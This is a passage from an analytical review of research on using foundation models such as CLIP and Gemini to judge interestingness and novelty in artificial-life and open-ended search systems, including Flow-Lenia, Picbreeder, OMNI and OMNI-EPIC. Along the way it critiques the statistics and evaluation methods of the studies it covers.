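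Khajehabdollahi and colleagues traced the ancestry of the solutions in the final archive. Solutions found on the 179 expeditions, together with their descendants, made up 42.2 per cent of the archive, give or take 13.7 points across the five runs. If every member had been equally likely to become a parent, the expected share would have been 4.64 per cent. The researchers conclude that expeditions open up new regions for later steps to explore.

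But members were not equally likely to become parents. The program weighted its choice by the fourth power of CLIP novelty, so a result far from the rest of the archive in CLIP's embedding will have many offspring, which will tend to be novel and have offspring of their own. The large share therefore shows mainly that expeditions produced results that CLIP rated as novel. It is weak evidence on whether those results were unusually fertile.

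The paper's other comparison, with solutions added within ten iterations of an expedition, is fairer because those solutions faced the same preference for novelty. Their descendants averaged only 3.45 per cent of the archive. Still, each of them came from a single small mutation, while an expedition's solution was the product of 5,600 simulations. Counting descendants in a search that picks parents at random would better measure how productive the expeditions were.

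### Can familiar words lead to unfamiliar places?

The vocabulary in both systems is conventional, but that might not matter. Flow-Lenia can't make a lava lamp, so a search aimed at one has to settle for whatever the rules allow, which could be something nobody has a name for. On this view, a goal can lead the search to new patterns even if the search never reaches it. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues defend their missed targets in this way, arguing that an expedition succeeds if it leaves the region the search had been exploring.

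An earlier experiment gives the idea some support. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that learned instructions such as "grow red lion" in a small simulated world, then made up new ones by swapping words. Fewer than half of the new instructions were achievable, and impossible ones included "grow red lamp". Agents that pursued the instructions they made up interacted with more of their surroundings, for example by sometimes carrying water to the furniture. They also succeeded on 76 per cent of held-out instructions, compared with 51 per cent for agents that made up none.

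Whether the invented instructions made sense mattered more than whether they could be carried out. Agents whose invented instructions included sensible but impossible ones did about as well on held-out instructions as agents given only achievable ones. When the researchers mixed random strings of words into the list, the improvement on held-out instructions was no longer statistically detectable, although exploration still increased. However, the agent had learned what its words meant in that world from descriptions of what it had just done, and CLIP has had no such training in Flow-Lenia.

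The results from Lenia are less favourable to the compass argument. If missing the target were the source of discovery, the hardest goals should have been the most productive. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues report that simple geometric goals were easier to reach than natural forms, and that the geometric ones tended to produce the larger clusters of descendants. (Those clusters carry the same CLIP bias as the family tree, so this is suggestive at best.)

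A distant target isn't enough by itself, either. Reinke and colleagues tried setting goals in Lenia using a network with random weights, which made the goals points in a meaningless space. The search did no better than trying random parameters, and worse than searches whose goals referred to learned or hand-chosen features. This suggests that Expedition & Expansion owes some of its success to CLIP's embedding, which is at least organised enough to be used for picking a sensible archive member to start from. Sending expeditions to random points in that embedding would show whether describing goals in words adds anything.

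The system also handles its failures badly. An expedition runs 5,600 simulations in search of the closest match to a sea urchin, and only the final result enters the archive. If pushing Flow-Lenia towards something impossible does produce strange by-products, the system discards most of them for not looking enough like the familiar target. Keeping a few of the candidates that were far from everything in the archive would take almost no extra compute, since the system has already simulated and embedded them.

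Finally, neither project tested whether its results were unfamiliar. A result can be familiar and still be far from everything else in an archive, as a convincing jellyfish would be if the archive contained no other jellyfish. Neither project had people compare the results, although Khajehabdollahi and colleagues say they want diversity that is meaningful to humans.

Goals don't have to be expressed in words. Three members of the Expedition & Expansion team later worked with Cvjetko and colleagues on an agent that intervenes in Lenia while it runs, adding or removing small amounts of matter. One of its goals is to keep the total mass at a given number, with a penalty for each intervention. Creating a pattern that maintains itself incurs the smallest penalty, so the agent learned to make solitons without being rewarded for making them. When the target mass was high, it made several separate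 solitons whose masses added up to the target, although the goal didn't call for more than one. Anyone can check the total by adding up the numbers on the grid.

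## Do models and people pick the same images?

Few of the artificial-life searches compared a model's choices with people's, but studies of photographs, drawings and evolved pictures have. These studies suggest that models agree moderately well with people about existing pictures, but less reliably when the model's choices determine which pictures come next.

### Photographs

Everyday photographs are the easy case for comparing people and models. For *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) collected 1,000 of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr and asked five people about each photograph, "Is this image interesting to you?" Most answers were yes for nearly every photograph. The answer from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was also yes for nearly all of them, so the answers were useless for ranking the photographs.

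Abdullahu and Grabner then asked which photograph was more interesting in each of 2,500 pairs. GPT-4o was biased towards whichever photograph came second. When the researchers swapped the order, only 64 per cent of its answers stayed the same, and they discarded the other pairs. On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the five people 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This figure was 73.8 per cent when at least four of the five people agreed, and 56.5 per cent when they split three to two.

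A search program that compared each pair once, in random order, would do worse than these figures. If the discarded answers are no better than chance, overall agreement falls to 0.64 × 66.2 + 0.36 × 50 ≈ 60 per cent.

Matching people's choices is difficult partly because people disagree with each other. At least four of the five people agreed on 56.3 per cent of pairs, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected by chance. Even on the pairs where people agreed, GPT-4o was only slightly better than much simpler methods. One of these, picking the photograph with more comments on Flickr, matched people 68 per cent of the time.

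The study also tested CLIP. GPT-4o wrote a few hundred descriptions of what an interesting image looks like, and CLIP scored each photograph by its cosine similarity to their average. These scores matched people's choices on 60.3 per cent of the pairs. A single layer of weights, fitted to CLIP's embeddings using people's choices as training data, predicted human choices on new pairs with 77.5 per cent accuracy. CLIP's embeddings therefore hold a good deal of information about what people find interesting in photographs, but plain cosine similarity to a description, the kind of measure ASAL relies on, recovers little of it. Fitting weights instead would require human choices from the same domain, which an unfamiliar domain lacks.

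### Drawings and generated pictures

*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4o, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, on pictures that human raters had already scored for creativity. Creativity isn't quite the same as interestingness, but the two judgments are close enough for the results to be useful.

Correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on 992 AI-generated images, and from 0.29 to 0.68 on 1,500 sketches that people drew by hand, completing an abstract starting shape. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated most strongly with people's on both sets.

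For the sketches, Orwig and Beaty also measured edge density, the share of an image's pixels where brightness changes sharply, which is a crude indicator of how much someone has drawn. Edge density correlated with human ratings at 0.64, better than five of the six models. After they corrected for it, the models' correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.17 and 0.56. So some of the agreement on sketches comes from models and people both rating busier drawings higher, although the best model's ratings clearly reflected something more.

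The models also rated sparse drawings lower than people did. People gave the sketches an average of 2.95 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19, even though the instructions were to ignore artistic quality and focus on the originality of the idea. The models rated the polished AI-generated images higher than people did. This bias does little harm when all the candidates are equally elaborate, but it could matter in artificial life, where one candidate may be a single small glider on an empty grid and the next a screen full of debris.

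### Picbreeder

When a judge rates a fixed set of pictures, somebody else has selected them, but in a search the judge's own choices affect which pictures it judges later. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, is the best-known case of people guiding a search this way.

Every picture on Picbreeder came from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness and colour. Its internal nodes apply functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A user chose the pictures they liked from a group, and the program bred the next group by randomly altering the networks behind the chosen pictures. When satisfied, the user published the result, and anyone else could "branch" it, meaning continue breeding from it.

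Branching let the pictures become more complex than one person would have had the patience to make them. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that users published more than 7,000 images, produced over more than 140,000 generations. The site's goal was to accumulate images "interesting to at least one user". This standard is much lower than the majority vote in the Flickr study, but it may be better for a search because a single enthusiast could continue an unpopular line of pictures. It also means that the archive reflects an unusual group of people, since most visitors showed little interest in breeding images.

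### When a classifier does the choosing

In *Automated Evolution of Interesting Images*, Auerbach (2012) replaced the users with Google's search by image, breeding CPPN pictures for the number of results they returned. The theory was that people put the pictures they find interesting online. Evolution tended to converge on images of a single flat colour, probably because a plain colour matches many pictures.

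A neural network trained to recognise objects seemed better suited to judging images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used AlexNet, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.3 million examples. They first gave a classifier some pictures that Picbreeder users had bred and named. Its first guess was often related to the user's title, so people and the classifier seemed to recognise the same things.

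The search program then used the classifier to select pictures. For each of the 1,000 categories, it kept the picture with the highest confidence score so far. At every step it altered one of these pictures at random, and if the new version scored higher in any category, it replaced that category's picture. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88 per cent, similar to the figure for real photographs. But a person would not have guessed the category from the picture. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, but neither had the object's overall shape.

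The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures and were disappointed. Their explanation is that a classifier only needs to learn what separates one category from another, not everything that makes a starfish look like a starfish. A picture can contain the distinguishing features and look nothing like any photograph in the category. Adding more copies of a feature often raised the classifier's confidence slightly further.

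The experiment shows that people and a model can agree about pictures people selected but disagree about pictures the model selected. Picbreeder's users had already removed images that looked meaningless to them, so the first test couldn't show how the classifier would respond to those. The second test was a search for such images, guided by AlexNet's confidence. ASAL's prompt searches work the same way, but use CLIP's similarity instead.

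The results with CPPNs give little support to the idea that a simulation's rules protect ASAL by limiting which pictures can appear. CPPNs also restrict the search, to regular and often symmetrical patterns, yet their images fooled AlexNet far more easily than images from an unrestricted search over raw pixels. The raw-pixel search reached a median confidence of only 22 per cent, after four times as many generations.

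Two attempted remedies had mixed results. The first was retraining the classifier with an extra category for fooling images. Its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 per cent, but it also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the extra category. It had apparently learned to detect images made by CPPNs, whether or not they showed anything, so a search that used it would have rejected much of what people liked.

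The other remedy was to use more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network and tested them on a second with the same design and training data, the two gave the same top label for 64 per cent of the images. Both were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent. Checking with a second network outside the search would therefore have cast doubt on most of the images. Adding networks to the search was less effective. When the score was the average confidence of three networks, evolution still found images that scored above 90 per cent for 231 categories. This difference supports Khajehabdollahi and colleagues' use of DINO as an outside check.

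AlexNet is far weaker than current models, and it had to choose among its 1,000 categories even when a picture belonged in none of them. Those are good reasons not to apply the numbers to CLIP. But the problem has persisted since AlexNet, as the "novelty hacking" in Flow-Lenia showed.

### The Innovation Engine

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also saw promise in the method. Some of their pictures resembled their categories once a viewer knew the label, and a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming accepted a set of them. They proposed the Innovation Engine, which combines a search for variety with a neural network that recognises interesting differences, and hoped it would produce creative work indefinitely. The first version defined variety by the network's 1,000 photographic categories.

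Lehman, Risi and Clune's *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* extended innovation engines from flat images to 3D objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidence scores, so a single bad view could sharply lower the result. For example, five views at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give only 0.06. Requiring high scores from every angle should make it harder to fool the classifier with an object than with a flat image.

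This project did test its results on people, in an online survey with 23 participants and 20 questions. For each question, participants ranked three renderings by how much they resembled a named category. The classifier had assigned one to that category with high confidence, another with moderate confidence, and the third to a different category. Participants mostly ranked them in that order, and the rendering from the wrong category never came first. But they knew what to look for and were judging resemblance, so the survey doesn't show that they found the objects interesting or would have recognised them without help.

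Some of the classifier's confidence also came from the background. Letting evolution choose the background colour raised the scores significantly. The researchers had expected something like this, since a network trained on photographs may recognise a fish partly by the blue water around it.

They acknowledge that the engine has a deeper limitation because its criterion for what is interesting never changes. It can find an unusual banana or an elegant goblet, but an object unlike anything in the 1,000 categories has no category to compete in. However remarkable that object is, it will survive only if the classifier mistakes it for something else.

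### Gemini in place of people

A vision-language model has no fixed list of categories, so it might be a better substitute for Picbreeder's users. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro use it in place of people.

Each session begins with a sample of 100 pictures from the shared archive. Gemini picks one to branch, or starts from random networks, and then breeds from groups of 15 pictures for 20 generations. At the end it must publish and title one picture. Separate instances of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influence which ones appear in later sessions. A full run of 2,000 sessions produces an archive of 2,000 images. The team repeated each experiment six times from different random seeds and compared the results with 9,758 images from the original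 site.

The human and Gemini sessions aren't fully comparable because they differed in goal and length. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, an announcement of the work, describes the agents as having "no explicit definition of what counts as progress". But Gemini's instructions begin with the goal to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", whereas Picbreeder's users chose what they liked. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, while a few lasted hundreds. The team fixed Gemini's at 20 because, when it could decide for itself, it published almost at once and stopped. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well Gemini breeds familiar objects than of what it would pursue with no goal.

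Earle and colleagues measured four things. **Semantic recall** asks how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 common objects. A model called SigLIP 2, which embeds pictures and words in one space as CLIP does, compares every picture with every noun:

semantic recall = the average, over all the nouns, of the highest sim(noun, picture) for any picture in the archive.

(The paper describes this as a distance, but its results treat higher as better, so the published figures are presumably similarities.)

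**Visual coverage** measures how widely the pictures spread in an embedding. The program picks one picture, then the one farthest from it, then the one farthest from both, and continues until it has 100 representatives. The score is the largest distance from any picture to its nearest representative, so a higher score means more varied pictures. **Semantic coverage** applies the same measure to one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for each picture.

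**Tree balance** measures how evenly descent is spread across the family tree of published pictures. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

| Who made the choices | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
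| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With default settings, Gemini produced recognisable objects. Its semantic recall was close to people's and clearly better than chance. On both measures of variety, it was about level with random choices.

Semantic recall favours familiar images by design. A striking picture that resembles none of the 1,824 objects adds nothing to the score, so the metric can't measure the discoveries that matter in an unfamiliar domain. Gemini was also instructed to do the task that semantic recall measures, which makes its high score less surprising. People scored slightly higher without any such instruction, which fits the suspicion that they also prefer familiar forms.

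The difference in quality may be larger than the scores indicate. Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative, with sharper and more refined images, though the gap in semantic recall is only 0.002. But they knew which archive was which, and no outside judges compared the two. They suggest user studies as a next step. For now, every score in the table except tree balance depends on a foundation model's embedding of the pictures or captions.

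### Favourites and short steps

Gemini's main failing was repetition. Its archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one picture, such as a fox or a fishbone. It also kept branching from the same parents, which made its family trees less balanced than the human one. The researchers write that the model "always has a clear favorite", even when choosing from an archive full of noise. Forcing it to select at random part of the time made the pictures more varied but barely changed this favouritism.

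Memory did not solve the problem. With no record of earlier steps, Gemini published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527, far below chance. Remembering one step brought coverage back up to 0.614, but remembering ten lowered it again. With ten steps of memory, several runs filled up with nearly photorealistic images of drink-can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), an interactive companion to the paper, replays one of these runs, in which the top-rated pictures are all can lids with a perfect average of 5. The same model made and rated the lids, so its ratings were unlikely to discourage more of them.

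People also took larger steps between published pictures. The paper traces the ancestry of two similar pictures of cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. Gemini's began with a picture it titled "Chrome Bird", moved to "Driver's Seat" and "Dashboard View", and stayed with cars and their parts until it reached "Chrome Roadster". These are two hand-picked examples, so they don't measure how large the difference is overall.

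The difference between models' and people's choices may matter because a judge that favours whatever best matches its current idea will tend to miss accidental discoveries. Someone who wanted a car would not have chosen the frog. The car emerged because one person liked the frog as a frog and another later noticed that it could become a car. In an unfamiliar domain, accidents of this kind may be the only way to reach the most interesting results.

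Replacing a quarter of Gemini's selections with random actions helped a little, raising visual coverage to 0.638 while semantic recall stayed about the same. More randomness made the pictures harder to recognise. In the most random setup, Gemini chose only which picture to branch and how to rate the results, and every step in between was random. A few recognisable forms still appeared, although semantic recall was only 0.082.

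One comparison does not rely on a foundation model. Earle and colleagues took a CPPN that draws a skull from one of the model-run archives and varied its connections one at a time. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull. In a skull that Picbreeder's users had bred, single connections controlled meaningful features, such as whether the mouth opened or an eye winked. Single connections in the model-bred skull did not control features this cleanly, though the image stayed more coherent than one from a network trained directly on the target image. One skull of each kind can't establish a general rule, but the test shows that networks with quite different structures can produce similar pictures.

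### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder had many users with different tastes, while the default experiment used one model. The team therefore used another model to generate up to 1,000 personality traits and assigned one at random to each session. Some were vague ("You act like a joyful dancer moving to an unseen rhythm") and others were specific, such as looking for the yellow of a lemon rind.

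When Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from one of two continents and in one of two age groups, its choices between everyday photographs were identical in every case. Giving Gemini personalities did change its behaviour, perhaps because they described tastes directly. With only ten personalities, the archive split into separate areas, each filled by one agent. One agent, whose trait was searching for the dry red of terracotta clay, published many nearly identical red swatches.

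With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage rose to 0.734, just above the human figure of 0.730. By this measure, Gemini's archive covered at least as wide a range of subjects as the human one, but 10 to 20 per cent of it was dense, uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, which were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to the fooling images of a decade earlier.

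These patterns could account for the high score by themselves. To get a coverage of 0.734, an archive needs just 101 pictures whose captions are all at least that far from one another. The rest can be anything, including copies. Ten to 20 per cent of a 2,000-image archive is 200 to 400 pictures, which is more than enough. A person would probably describe nearly all of them as noise. Gemini has to write a sentence about each one, and if it describes one as rippling water and the next as a circuit board, they count as two distinct subjects in the score.

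The same model also chose the pictures and wrote the captions. An agent looking for the visual equivalent of a siren may choose a meaningless texture, and the model may then describe something specific in that texture when it writes the caption. Some traits strongly favored noise, including a fondness for "the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception". Here a novelty score based on a foundation model appears to have rewarded images very like Hughes and colleagues' television static.

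It would help to remove the noisy patterns and recalculate the coverage. Another useful check, which the team proposes, is to caption each picture several times and see whether the description stays the same. A picture of a fox should be captioned as a fox every time, but a texture captioned first as a forest and then as a carpet probably shows neither.

The personalities may still have brought a real improvement. Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on captions, also rose from 0.614 to 0.665, and semantic recall did not fall. The team suggests that an agent with unusual taste rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 pictures it was offered, so it had to start from something it would not have chosen. Something similar happened between the frog and the car. However, the noisy patterns could also have raised visual coverage, so how much of the gain is meaningful is unclear.

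### Newer models

More capable models did not do better at this task. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to the model in the main experiments, scored lower on semantic recall and often got stuck on mushroom-like forms. Smaller versions of Gemini 2.5 drifted towards noise, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models ended up with only noise. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro, matched human ratings best among the six models Orwig and Beaty tested. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the pattern in the fooling images, where a judge that did well on finished pictures did badly when it controlled the search.

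Nobody seems to have published a repeat with later models, perhaps partly because of the cost. Earle and colleagues estimate that one run with full memory, long enough to match the size of the human archive, would cost about $10,000. They had spent around $150,000 on Gemini while developing and using the system.

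## Can models pick worthwhile tasks in an unfamiliar environment?

In Picbreeder, a poor choice wastes little time because the next group of pictures appears at once. An agent that learns by trial and error loses more time to a poor choice, since it may need millions of steps of practice on a single task. Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI so that a language model could help decide which tasks are worth the effort.

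### Learnable but boring

OMNI's program first works out what the agent is able to learn, which doesn't require a foundation model. It keeps track of how often the agent succeeds at each task and compares the recent success rate with an earlier one. In simplified form,

learning progress = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |.

A task scores 0 if the agent always or never completes it. If the success rate has risen from 10 to 30 per cent, the task scores 0.2, and the agent practises it more.

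This filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it leaves a huge number of trivial ones. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood will make quick progress at collecting two, and then three. To remove these, the language model receives a list of what the agent can already do and sorts the other tasks into interesting and boring. The agent then spends little time on the boring ones.

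In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions; and AI2-THOR, a simulated household. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or using learning progress alone. Language models have improved a lot since then.

However, the experiments were a weak test of the model's judgment. The researchers used a hand-designed oracle as a stand-in for human opinion instead of asking people which tasks were worthwhile. The prompt for Crafter also included examples that labelled repeats of a task as boring, so the model was partly applying a rule it had just received.

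That rule might still work in an unfamiliar environment. A model can recognize "collect two wood" as a minor variation on "collect one wood" whatever "wood" means, because only the number differs. Preferring a pickaxe to another drink of water is harder because it requires information about what pickaxes are for. Crafter's tasks have ordinary names, so the model could draw on its training data about wood, tools and Minecraft. If the names were invented words, it could still recognize repeats but would have little basis for preferring the pickaxe.

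Whether one task is a trivial variation on another depends on how the environment works. In the Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive with three live neighbours but not with four. A model that classified "give a dead cell four live neighbours" as a trivial variation on "give a dead cell three live neighbours" would skip a task that helps reveal a basic rule of that environment.

The model also has to judge what the agent has already learned. OMNI's language model misjudged this in a test with synonymous task descriptions. Two descriptions that mean the same thing to an English speaker may be different tasks to an agent that learned each phrase separately. This mismatch would presumably be worse in a less familiar environment.

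Zhang and colleagues do not directly discuss domains where human notions of interest no longer apply. Two of them, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, came closer to doing so a year later.

### Environments written in code

OMNI selects tasks within worlds that somebody has already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the worlds as well. Their system works in a loop:

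1. The program picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agent failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes Python code for the simulated world, the agent's rewards and a test of success.
4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
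5. An agent practises the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar one.
6. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the language model revises the task a limited number of times before storing it as a failure.

The agent was a simulated R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, which could drive forwards and backwards, turn and jump. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. The check in step 4 rejected only one task, so most of the selection happened in step 2, when the model decided what to propose.

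Faldor and colleagues tested whether the requests for interesting tasks mattered by removing them from the prompt and skipping step 4. They then placed every task on a map, using a text model's embedding of its description and code, and counted how many squares each version of the system reached. The full system reached more squares, and they report a p-value below 0.05, but they ran each version only three times. If each run counts as one observation, an exact two-sided version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even when every run of one version beats every run of the other. The difference may well be real, but three runs per version are too few to establish it.

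Another comparison, with five runs per version, counted the tasks the agent had learned that a foundation model labeled interesting. The full system again scored higher, but the result is circular because a foundation model had also screened that system's tasks.

The project included a study in which 50 people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting. Their answers matched the automatic test of success 72.7 per cent of the time. But if the videos had the same mix of outcomes as the run above, with 16 successes in 22 attempts, a viewer who answered yes every time would have matched the test just as often.

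### How unfamiliar were the worlds?

Python can describe any world that a computer can simulate, so in principle this approach could produce very strange ones. Faldor and colleagues call that goal Darwin Completeness and acknowledge that their system falls short of it. The system writes code only for PyBullet, a simulator of ordinary mechanics, so the experiments do not involve invented physical laws.

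The tasks are familiar too. The robot kicks a ball into a goal, crosses a rainbow-coloured bridge, knocks over a tower of blocks, searches a building for a person, and jumps over logs that roll towards it. This is partly by design, since the prompt for one experiment defines interesting tasks as novel, useful to humans and fun to watch, and suggests "real-world tasks or video games" as inspiration.

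The description of one task the researchers chose to display, a construction site cleanup, includes much that its code does not. In the description, a bulldozer pushes piles of dirt, an excavator swings its arm and bucket, and the robot sorts bricks, scrap metal and planks into bins. In the code, the bulldozer is a yellow box and the excavator is a turquoise ball that moves in a circle. There are no piles of dirt, and all the debris is the same pale grey. In two other tasks, the lava and the water are slabs of the same size in different colours.

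A reader of the description might find the construction site interesting, but the robot would encounter only some boxes and a ball. The model that checks new tasks receives both the code and the description, so it could in principle detect the difference. Faldor and colleagues did not test how much the model relies on the code and how much on the description.

They searched online and did not find the same environments, but they write that they can't rule out similar ones in the model's training data. The search is a weak test of novelty, because a scene made entirely of common parts can still be absent from the web. They also suggest that the task generator and the judge could work well beyond the range of human data if they could draw on a growing archive of discoveries, but leave this for future research.

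An archive could plausibly help a model spot repeats in a world unlike any that people have described. It would supply the experience that the training data lacks, so the model could compare each new result with what the search had already found. It is less clear how an archive would help the model decide which differences matter. The entries in this archive are also mostly the model's own descriptions, so the model might compare descriptions of two construction sites when the worlds contain only boxes.

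### People also depend on familiar cues

A person in a strange world would have some of the same difficulties. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the size of these difficulties in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that kept the layout and goal but hid or changed various cues. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

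| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
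| Empty space disguised, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because they could no longer tell that the key was worth fetching first. In the version with every visual cue masked, players' paths were almost completely random. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the people who found it hardest left, the average time of 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

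These results cast doubt on using human choices as the standard for judging models in a truly unfamiliar environment. A model whose choices seemed random in the fully masked game would be doing no worse than people.

The results are more encouraging for worlds that are only partly unfamiliar. Hiding the fact that keys open doors slowed players less than hiding which blocks were objects. With plain blocks and no decoys, players could still assume that anything that stood out was worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. A foundation model may have learned similar general assumptions, which could help it in a world whose contents it has never encountered.

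Misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did. A model may therefore be worse at judging what is interesting in a scene that looks familiar but works differently than in one with no recognisable features. Artificial life has many misleadingly familiar scenes, including Lenia patterns that look like microbes.

Dubey and colleagues also used a simpler game to compare people with a learning algorithm that had no knowledge of the world. The algorithm explored by curiosity and got no reward until it finished the game. It took about 4 million actions with either familiar or unfamiliar graphics, while people took about 3,000 with familiar graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. Familiarity biased the people, but even with unfamiliar graphics, the unbiased algorithm needed about 600 times as many actions as they did. A biased judge can therefore be a much better choice when practice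 is limited, as long as enough of its assumptions hold.

### Games without instructions

Recent benchmarks put language models in a similar position. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated objective. The games are meant to test abilities including goal-setting, which is close to an interestingness judgment because the paper defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions.

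*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that, in an early version with six games, the organisers ranked entries by levels completed and broke ties in favour of fewer actions. These scores don't measure whether an agent can pick worthwhile tasks, though. In the final evaluation, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, so a program might complete a level by working through the possible states in order, without judging which were interesting. Another agent might pick out the right object immediately but fail because it couldn't work out the moves.

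*Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents a solver for these games, gives a reason to expect familiarity to matter for models as it does for people. As part of the reasoning behind its design, the paper says that language models bring strong expectations from arcade and video games about what objects mean and what counts as progress. A model can finish a game in a few hundred moves when those expectations fit, but when they mislead it, each later action reinforces the mistake. Misleading pictures caused the same problem for Dubey and colleagues' players, but a model may not recover from it.

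In one game from *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery in text-based games, Gemini completed seven of eight levels when it had the rules and only two when it did not. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in discovering how the game world worked. However, this is a single game, and the two runs are not perfectly matched, because Gemini used 1,558 steps with the rules and 1,039 without them.

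The same project rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games so that the player read short strings of text instead of a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being given the rules, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The text versions don't match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. But the result suggests that current models can discover unfamiliar rules quite well, and that part of their trouble with such games comes from the visual format. If this also applies to judging interestingness, a model might judge a simulation better from a written record than from the images ASAL uses.

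None of these studies tests whether a model can choose worthwhile goals in a scrambled environment. Dubey and colleagues scrambled the pictures but tested people rather than models. The game benchmarks score models on finishing levels, not on choosing goals. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC let a model choose the tasks but keep the familiar names.

Researchers could test whether OMNI depends on familiar concepts by rerunning it in Crafter with an invented word in place of each noun and verb, leaving the game itself unchanged. The agent would receive the same rewards, so the new names should make little difference to how well it learns a given task. If OMNI still beat learning progress alone, its language model would be judging something about how the tasks relate to each other. If the advantage disappeared, the model would have been relying on what it knew about wood and pickaxes. A version with misleading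 names, where "drink water" meant attacking a zombie, would show whether misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones. People could choose tasks under the same conditions for comparison.

### A model that only observes

*TerraLingua* (2026) uses a foundation model to interpret an unfamiliar world, but not to choose what happens there. The world is a grid in which agents with limited lifespans, each run by a language model, must find food. They can talk, reproduce, and leave writings that outlast them and that later agents can read and change. A separate system, the AI Anthropologist, uses language models to read the logs and describe individual behaviour, group structure, and how the writings develop.

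The argument for this arrangement is that with a conventional measure, someone must decide in advance what to count, while an open-ended society may produce kinds of novelty nobody anticipated. A model that reads the logs freely isn't limited to a fixed list. Its descriptions also never affect the agents, so the society can't drift towards whatever the model favours, as Gemini's Picbreeder archive drifted towards drink-can lids. If the model misses something, another reader can still find the evidence in the logs.

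However, the society is fairly familiar. Its members learned to write from human text and communicate in ordinary language. One of them, running on GPT-5.1, wrote "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." *TerraLingua* reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance, all standard subjects of social science. The agents may have developed these because their training text described human societies, or the observer may have fitted ambiguous events into familiar categories.

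The code and full dataset are public, so anyone can compare the observer's descriptions with those of people who read the same logs. Agreement would be good evidence that the observer describes this society as people would. It would be weaker evidence that the observer could do the same for unfamiliar societies, because the agents, the observer and the readers share a culture. A harder test would use agents that had never learned a human language and had to invent their own signals. The observer would then have to work out what the signals did before it could judge whether any were interesting.

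## Can models see what matters under unfamiliar physical laws?

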